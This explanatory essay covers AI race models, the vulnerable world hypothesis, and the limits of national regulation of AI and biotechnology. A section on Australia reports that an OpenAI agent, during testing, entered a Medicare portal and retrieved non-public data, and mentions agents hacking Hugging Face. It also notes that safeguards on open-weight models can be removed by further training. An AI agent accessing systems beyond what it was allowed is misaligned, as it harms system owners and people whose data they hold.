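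When *n* teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a team that reduces its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, by an amount proportional to 1/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the safety level and *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team also takes more risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Each team therefore chooses the safety level at which the gain and the loss balance, *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

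The model's most surprising result is that more information can increase risk. For two completely hostile teams with μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows its own capability, and 42% if everyone's capability is public. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. However, when enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information. Taken at face value, the result is an argument against the inspections that rivals seem to need to reassure each other.

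But these teams choose once and can't react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low levels of danger, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in the second payoff table, and at high levels only restraint is.

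Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Transparency therefore helps only if the parties have time to respond to what they see, which states usually do unless AI progress becomes extremely fast. Faster safety progress also favours restraint, but a race is still possible even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-maximising firms, and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

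*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. As the states come to see losing control as worse, the outcome can move from an unavoidable race to a trust problem, and then to a pause that both sides want anyway. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. The model can also end with the leader pausing out of fear while the state behind races to take advantage. Reassuring the leader wouldn't help in that case, so an agreement would have to offer the laggard something, perhaps a share of the benefits. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

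Cooperation is also harder when a danger builds up slowly. In the repeated game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice earns more points in every round. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points in total, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by the chance that no disaster wipes out their winnings. The pair does better by choosing safety once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, even though neither player has a reason to switch to it in any single round.

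### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

All these models have a handful of players. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if the weakest link were any individual on Earth. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Bostrom thinks many cities would not have survived the discovery.

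Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

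If one malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions, he argues, the world couldn't tolerate a single state without adequate controls, even one that refused them out of respect for privacy. As an example of adequate control, he describes a device with cameras and microphones that everybody has to wear. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Some institution would also need the power to compel reluctant states. Critics who use "global governance" to mean central control would be right about this particular argument.

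Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. One commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often miss how narrow Bostrom's case for mass surveillance is, since it depends on a black ball of this kind.

Global governance meant to prevent a catastrophe could itself cause one, and Bostrom acknowledges much of this objection. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival state left to show that something better was possible. A participant in the online discussion *What do you think about the vulnerable world hypothesis?* adds that states have more reason than individuals to pursue such weapons, so global surveillance would give power to the more dangerous party. The risk of capture would also accumulate over time. A world authority with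 a 1% chance each year of falling permanently into the wrong hands would have a 39% chance of doing so within 50 years.

Bostrom also suggests milder remedies. For example, a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. This would reduce the number of potential actors from billions to perhaps a few dozen, but it works only if the dangerous technology needs a scarce ingredient. Where it doesn't, he points out that the warning might come only days or hours before the disaster, so surveillance could prevent it only if states had already built the system. They could in theory build one and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that even this might make oppression more likely, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. Taken alone, the point about timing would support surveillance against almost any imaginable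 danger, and nobody knows how probable a black ball is. The hypothesis is therefore a good argument for controlling particular ingredients, but a much weaker one for watching everyone now.

### Where AI and biological risks fit

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that experts who met in Venice called for the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) draw on experience with climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether and how the global public good framework helps. But "AI safety" covers several activities that need different amounts of cooperation.

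| Problem | Closest kind | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Single best effort | Any capable laboratory that shares its results |
| AI misuse | Weakest link | Everyone who supplies a sufficiently capable model |
| Loss of control | Mutual restraint | The leading developers and their governments |
| Pathogen surveillance | Between combined effort and weakest link | As many countries as possible |
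| Laboratory accidents | Combined effort, or weakest link if one laboratory is far worse | Every country with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens |

Each row is open to dispute. For example, one laboratory could discover a method for controlling advanced AI and give it to the world, but the discovery would not protect anyone from developers who ignore it. Research may therefore be a single best effort, while adoption depends on restraint or weakest links. Even research would not be a single best effort if the method worked only on the inventing company's systems, or if the company kept it secret.

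Misuse comes closest to a pure weakest-link problem when the tool is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run it. A single release can undo every other supplier's safeguards. But the harm doesn't depend only on the weakest supplier, because countries can partly protect themselves. For example, a hospital with good computer security is safer from AI-assisted attacks wherever the model came from.

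Pathogen surveillance depends most on the least prepared country, because an outbreak can spread there unnoticed. Extra effort by other countries still helps, since testing at their airports may catch the outbreak later. Economists call this a "weaker-link" good. How much cooperation is needed to prevent laboratory accidents depends on whether most of the risk comes from a few careless laboratories or from small risks at a great many. Outsiders can't easily check which is the case.

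Disagreement about values complicates international cooperation. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods when it was unclear how many people wanted them, and he distinguishes what people collectively desire from what is desirable under a moral theory. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a pandemic, but a worldwide slowdown of AI is more contentious because it would also delay things that many people want.

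Loss of control is probably the hardest of the five risks to place, because the amount of cooperation it needs can change. While only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems, restraint by those companies and their governments would address most of the danger. As the cost falls, more actors can build equally powerful systems, and an agreement that needed only two governments gradually comes to need 20 participants, or 200.

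## Why artificial intelligence is hard for one country to regulate

A national AI law is easiest to enforce when the developer, the servers and the users are all in the country. Outside the United States and China, often only the users are. Such a government can regulate what its citizens and businesses do with AI, but the people who decide how to build and test the most capable models live under another government.

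### Ways around a national rule

Most people reach AI models over the internet, and the servers may be on another continent. A government can fine the company's local office or order internet providers to block the service, but users often get around blocks. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools for evading blocks. The order still had some effect on OpenAI, which wanted its Italian users back and added privacy notices and an age check within a month.

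Courts also hesitate to extend a national order to the rest of the world. In 2024 Australia's online safety regulator told the social network X to remove a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid it from users in Australia, but they could still watch it by using software that disguised their location. A federal judge declined to prolong an order to hide the video worldwide, partly because the order would have controlled what people in other countries could see.

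With an open-weight model, there may be no foreign server to block. When the Italian authority blocked the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, Italians could still download the model's parameters or use a copy run by another company. A developer can't recall copies already saved, and users can remove the built-in safeguards with modest further training. Governments can still regulate the businesses that use such a model and the websites that distribute it, but this does little to stop users who hide from the authorities.

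A developer can also carry out the regulated activity in another country. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs, then dropped that part of the case because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Moving a whole company is harder, since it needs researchers, chips and a lot of electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, stayed in San Francisco after California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025. The government of the country a company leaves may also object. After the start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore and Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal.

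Relocation may matter more as a bargaining chip, because governments want the investment. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian government hopes training models locally would give it "access and influence" with frontier companies. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese argued that trying to stop AI would leave the country open to "risks created elsewhere". The companies see Australian copyright law as an obstacle to training there. A country that wants more authority over developers may therefore have to offer them something, possibly a weaker rule on another subject.

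### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, can do harm in a country where nobody has bought or used them. On 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending during an internal evaluation entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and Albanese called the direct consequences minor. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order much of what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister later released.

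Before June, Australia could have done the most to prevent the breach by securing its own systems. It owned the outdated portal, and its agencies failed to notice the intrusion. It had much less power over OpenAI. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that the government had abandoned a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI in late 2025 and chosen to rely on existing law. Australia's new AI Safety Institute could only advise. Even the mandatory guardrails might not have covered a model that its developer was still testing abroad.

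The main obstacle to a prosecution in Australia was proving intention. The law's reach was less of a problem, because Australia's computer offences can apply to acts abroad that have results in Australia. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* explains that the prosecution must show that a person meant to cause the unauthorised access, which could be difficult when a model acts on its own. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, said that an agent has no legal personality and so can't hold an intention.

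This gap would exist even if OpenAI had its headquarters in Melbourne. The company's location does make evidence harder to get, because the records and staff are abroad and Australia would need American help to reach them. Australia never reached the point of seeking that help. In November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation.

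OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but Australia apparently could not require the company to report it. Under the Privacy Act, organisations must report serious breaches of personal information that they hold, so the duty falls on the victim rather than the intruder. There was also no sign that the agent had taken personal information. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that the decision to notify was theirs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and didn't mention the breach. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later said that Altman hadn't known about it.

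California, OpenAI's home state, has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days. But these reports go to California's emergency office, and the definition of an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It probably doesn't cover an intrusion into a foreign statistics portal.

How well a duty to report works also depends on how hard the company looks for breaches. OpenAI found the breach in old test records, which it began searching after its agents hacked the American AI company Hugging Face in July. Kwon agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search. If a law punished companies only for failing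 to report what they found, some would search less. Australia would therefore also have to require companies to keep and examine records. To check that they had done so, it would need access to data in the United States or an insider willing to talk.

The email arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September in the public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency running the portal. Staff saw it about 36 hours later. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was told on 15 September, and the prime minister's office on 19 September. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. OpenAI was responsible for the four weeks before the email, but Australia was responsible for losing the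 next nine days, and could avoid such a delay in future by giving companies a proper contact and telling its agencies whom to alert.

An Australian parliamentary committee can summon a witness who is in the country, but it has no practical way to make one come from California. In late September, The Straits Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would miss a Senate hearing (*Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*, 2026). Altman declined to attend a separate parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent Kwon, who opened with an apology, the newspaper reported (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Both companies were waiting for clearance for large data centres whose computing power they had agreed to buy, which was probably a large part of why OpenAI sent Kwon.

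On 10 November the government announced a law that it plans to introduce in 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier companies that wish to operate in Australia. They would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
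- report incidents rapidly;
- publish their safety frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with penalties. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model, which would avoid the need to prove intent. Another recommendation was to explore limits on authorities' use of a company's own reports against it, so that companies have less reason to withhold information.

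Most of these duties have force because OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep the Australian market. But a developer with no business in Australia would have little to lose there, and an agent it was testing could cause the same kind of breach as the one in June. Fines might not deter a very rich company either. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh as saying it was "almost impossible to fine them enough". Even so, public pressure seems to have changed OpenAI's conduct before any law passed. Kwon told the hearing that the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

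### Could two governments be enough?

Nearly all the frontier companies are American or Chinese, so Australia may only need the US and Chinese governments to regulate them properly. Each can inspect developers at home, seize their records and prosecute their executives without anyone else's consent. A pact between two states is far easier to negotiate than one among 193. If both enforced strict safety rules, other countries would get most of the protection without contributing anything. This is a good reason to start with these two governments, at least for dangers that both fear for themselves.

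The United States and China have less reason to prevent harm from AI when it falls mainly on other countries. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so if the harm from an AI disaster followed population, they would together bear about 21% of it. Even if they acted as one self-interested government, they would pay for a precaution only when each dollar prevented nearly $5 of harm worldwide. If harm followed economic output, they would bear over 40%, and the threshold would fall below $2.50. The two governments would therefore probably do a lot to prevent a catastrophe but much less to prevent smaller harms abroad. A breach of an Australian government website, for example, does almost no harm to people in the United States or China. The race between the two countries also gives each a reason to go easy on its own companies.

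Nearly four fifths of humanity live outside both countries and have no vote in either. That alone doesn't entitle them to a say, since American interest rates affect borrowers everywhere and nobody proposes letting foreigners vote on them. But people without a vote may still have a claim. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, a tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for smelter fumes that had damaged land in Washington State. By analogy, Australia could ask the United States to take reasonable care to prevent companies on its soil from damaging computers abroad. States disagree about how far such a duty extends to conduct online.

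Open-weight models also limit how long a rule for two countries' closed models could be effective. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. A rule that binds only closed models therefore delays the wide availability of a new capability by about four months. If the lag stayed the same, open-weight models would have matched the best public models of mid-June 2026 by mid-October, several weeks before Australia announced its plans and well before it could pass a law.

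The four-month lag is an average, and the gap may be larger or smaller for a particular skill. The agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model, which may have been ahead of anything public. Some open developers also train on the outputs of closed models, so withholding a closed model could slow them too. Four months can be valuable when defenders can use the closed model to repair software before attackers get an equivalent, but it helps much less against a danger that takes years to prepare for.

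The United States and China could remove much of this limit by also covering open releases, because many of the leading open developers are in one of the two countries. China would then have to restrain companies that win users abroad by giving their models away, and the pact would need more members as costs fell.

### What one jurisdiction can do abroad

A large enough market gives a regulator influence well beyond its borders. The European Union has about 450 million people, and its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

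Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in sales would risk a fine of up to $600 million.

These powers were only three months old when Australia announced its plans, so what companies did beforehand is better evidence. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

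European privacy law has a longer but mixed record. OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that it could return to the Italian market. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, had no office in the European Union and little business to protect there. European regulators have fined it more than €90 million but have struggled to collect the money. Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview in 2021 to stop collecting images of Australians' faces, but decided in 2024 not to pursue the company further.

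The AI Act might not have covered the Medicare breach even if the portal had been Belgian, because the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers could dispute this, since the code of practice calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life. But a government that wants reports of accidents during testing should explicitly require them by law.

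American export controls target supply instead. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they bind TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Few companies can make these chips, and customs officers can stop them at a border, unlike an open-weight model. This is also why chips feature in proposals for verification.

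The controls have caused real difficulty. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. Washington did not restrict those chips until October 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

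Chinese companies have also gone abroad to use chips that American export controls restrict in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model in a data centre there. Moving work abroad can therefore weaken even American rules. The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but they have not stopped them from publishing strong open models. Nobody can observe how far those developers would have got without the controls.

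The United States designed its export controls on AI chips mainly to preserve a military and technological lead. They impose no safety duties on American developers, and their terms follow American priorities. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, including allies such as Poland, and the Trump administration withdrew them in May. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China one of its more powerful chips, the H200, if the American government received 25% of the proceeds.

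The EU's AI Act puts people in the EU first, but it can also benefit people elsewhere, because a company that makes a model safer for Europe will rarely train a more dangerous one for Australia. However, Europeans decide which risks count as serious, and the incident reports go to EU authorities, who have no general duty to share them with the Australian government.

A state that controls the supply of chips can use that control to oppose other countries' regulations. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Australia depends on American companies for advanced chips, and Washington has already criticised its rules for technology firms, as Cyprus Mail noted. A strict Australian AI law could therefore put the country's chip supply at risk.

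## Why biotechnology is hard for one country to regulate

Australia might have kept the OpenAI agent out by securing one website, but it is much harder to keep an infection out of a country. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had very few deaths from COVID-19 for two years, but the closure also kept out tourists, foreign students and many of its own citizens. It began to reopen in 2022, after most New Zealanders had received vaccines developed abroad.

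### Why biological risks cross borders

People can carry an infection onto a plane before they feel ill. By 11 March 2020, ten weeks after the first reports from Wuhan, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted COVID-19 cases in 114 countries.

A disease that starts with a human mistake can spread as far as a natural one. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union, and within about a year it had spread around the world. The virus had hardly changed in two decades, so many scientists suspect a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident. If they are right, the countries the virus reached later had no authority over the work that released it.

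A government can't remove the danger by banning the equipment, because the same machines and methods produce vaccines and medicines. The skills are also widespread, because universities in most countries train microbiologists. AI may spread these skills further. Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) warns that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance on engineering pathogens, which used to take years of specialised training. But experts still see a significant barrier between digital tools and real biological systems, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which relays a Washington Post article.

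### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. It has 190 members, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. The convention does not list forbidden agents. A member may keep a dangerous agent if a peaceful or protective purpose, such as testing a vaccine, justifies the type and quantity.

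This broad wording lets the ban cover discoveries nobody foresaw in 1972, but it also makes a violation depend on purpose, which outsiders can't easily observe. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) adds that a modern weapon may be a series of steps involving data, design tools and laboratory work, which people can divide among several countries. Such a weapon may therefore leave no stockpile for inspectors to find.

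The BWC has no inspectors. During the treaty negotiations, the Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, was willing to do without them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, or more than 100 according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*. For more than a decade, Moscow blamed contaminated meat.

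The lack of inspections also hurts states that have done nothing wrong. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States of breaking the treaty through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026) points out that he produced no documentary evidence. Members exchange annual declarations about their laboratories, but nobody checks the declarations. A member can also complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it for an investigation.

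From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain facilities and allow visits to them. It would also have allowed investigations of suspected violations and created an organisation to run the system. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and research on defences against biological weapons.

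The first objection is serious. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme. But inconclusive inspections can still be useful. If a visit shows a discrepancy between what a state declared and what it has, other governments have a reason to ask questions, and a state planning to cheat would have to hide more. The second objection reflected national interest more directly, because the United States had a large biotechnology industry and biodefence programme, and so had more secrets to protect than most members.

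The Biological Weapons Convention has too few staff to run an inspection system. Its Implementation Support Unit had three employees for most of its existence, and in 2022 members agreed to add a fourth. The organisation that inspects for chemical weapons has about 500.

In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. But each paragraph is provisional until they accept the whole, and because the group works by consensus, a single member can block the result. On the first day of the August session, delegations reopened paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks.

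Iran and Russia have opposed parts of the text in recent sessions. The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification and resisted letting donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for poorer members. States also disagree over trade in biological materials and equipment. The treaty obliges members to give others the widest possible access to biology for peaceful purposes, as *BWC Article X* (2025) explains, so importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell. Exporting countries insist on their sovereign right to refuse a sale that might help someone make a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this dispute among the most deeply contested issues.

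The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Its draft would not create inspections even if it were adopted in full. It proposes one body to review scientific developments, another to organise help for members, and a further working group to discuss compliance and verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process could go "back to square one".

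In September 2025 Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He argued that the convention's other members should treat the speech as a political opening, even though no expert thought AI could solve the verification problem alone.

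*A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, describes what happened next. The White House published no plan, and the American delegation submitted no working paper to the December meetings in Geneva. Instead, the delegation held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The first question on its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested in a speech that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. American objections to the phrase "legally-binding" the following August suggest that the speech changed little.

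AI could still help analysts search public records for signs of a hidden programme. But the United States and Russia would both have to trust its findings, and a state accused on the basis of American software would have an obvious reason to reject them.

Despite these weaknesses, CBW Events argues that the treaty deserves some credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming as common as many people feared. Hardly any government claims a right to possess them. In *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, US Secretary of State Rubio (2025) called the ban a "fundamental cornerstone of global peace and security". The United States supports the ban but resists binding measures to check compliance.

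### The International Health Regulations

States have accepted more specific duties about outbreaks than about weapons. The 2005 International Health Regulations apply to 196 countries. A government that learns of an unusual outbreak has 48 hours to assess it. If the outbreak might become an international emergency, the government must tell the WHO within the next 24 hours. The WHO can also follow up news reports and other unofficial sources, and the government concerned must give a first reply to its inquiry within 24 hours.

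If the outbreak is serious enough, the WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of outside experts, and recommend measures such as testing travellers. The Regulations define these recommendations as non-binding. The WHO can't enter a country without permission or fine a government that hides an outbreak. In June 2025 a WHO expert group said it could not settle how COVID-19 began, partly because China had not supplied information it had requested.

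Governments also have a reason not to report outbreaks. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa lost much of its tourist season after giving a warning that benefited the whole world. The Regulations require countries to give the WHO their reasons for such restrictions, but not to compensate the country that reported the outbreak. Countries are therefore more likely to fulfil a duty to report if they also receive help when they do.

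In 2024 WHO members amended the International Health Regulations, adding a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and stronger commitments to help poorer countries obtain medical products. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said they would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. The final text doesn't support this, since it still defines the WHO's recommendations as non-binding. The fear stems from early in the negotiations, when some governments proposed deleting the word "non-binding" and the others refused.

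By then the United States was already leaving the WHO. Trump gave notice on his first day back in office, in January 2025, complaining about the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the political influence of other members and the size of American payments. The exit took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the American government. The WHO lost its largest donor and cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

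The United States has since made health agreements with individual countries, beginning with Kenya in December 2025, partly to detect outbreaks early. These agreements may work well with countries that want American money, but they are less likely to bring early warning from China. The United States also no longer votes on the rules that most other countries follow.

### What the Pandemic Agreement says about national law

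WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations. The treaty covers preparing for pandemics and distributing vaccines, tests and treatments. Article 22 explicitly denies the WHO any authority to change a country's laws or to require lockdowns, vaccination mandates or travel bans, contrary to critics' claim that the agreement would let the WHO override national law. No country has been able to ratify the agreement yet.

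Even Rebel News' hostile *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) acknowledges the provision, quoting Article 22, but it objects that Canada could join without a vote in Parliament. Under Canadian policy, a signed treaty goes before the House of Commons for at least 21 sitting days, and then the cabinet decides whether to join. The complaint about democratic control is fair, but the remedy would be a change in Canadian policy.

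A more careful version of the sovereignty objection is that the WHO can influence governments without binding them. A government may cite WHO advice as its reason for an unpopular measure, and voters can't remove the officials who gave the advice. The government is legally free to ignore that advice, though, and voters can still vote it out.

The main obstacle to the WHO's Pandemic Agreement is an unfinished annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Countries can't sign the agreement until the WHO's members adopt the annex. Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026 and now have until May 2027. A two-week round ended on 13 November without a final text, though WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported that the talks had advanced. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026)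 mentions progress on both access to pathogens and benefit sharing, and says three more rounds are planned from January to March.

The dispute goes back at least to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories. Foreign companies had used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford, and the government claimed sovereignty over the virus. So poorer countries also use sovereignty as a bargaining tool. They complain that they are expected to share samples under international rules but are promised little in return.

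Under the Pandemic Agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

The annex has to say which companies are covered and how firmly they are bound. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that virtually every regional bloc that spoke at the September round raised the question of contracts, and that developing countries wanted contracts that would bind drug makers. Rich countries have argued for anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymity would make it impossible to hold users to their promises. The African Group has proposed that states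 or regions keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer would need one agreement with them for access and another with the WHO for sharing benefits, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

However, two sets of contracts could delay vaccine development in a pandemic. Scientists posted the genome of the COVID-19 virus openly in January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days. The negotiators could reduce the delay by agreeing on standard contracts before a pandemic, but they haven't yet settled more basic matters. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Some delegations saw no reason to rush, but in November the WHO's director-general,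 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates that the deadline was the next pandemic.

### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Many of these companies compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy. The sale of DNA is one of the few points where a fairly small number of companies can prevent misuse by many more customers.

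A national rule that requires suppliers to screen DNA orders covers suppliers in one country and sometimes foreign suppliers that sell there. It doesn't cover a sale between two other countries. If somebody misuses DNA from such a sale and causes an outbreak, the disease can still reach the country with the strict rule. Screening also costs money and delays some harmless orders, so a strict rule may lead customers to buy from suppliers in other countries.

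| | Measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal framework of 2024, which Trump ordered officials to replace in May 2025 | Researchers who buy DNA with federal money |
| European Union | Law proposed by the European Commission in December 2025 | Suppliers on the EU market, if Parliament and member governments approve it |
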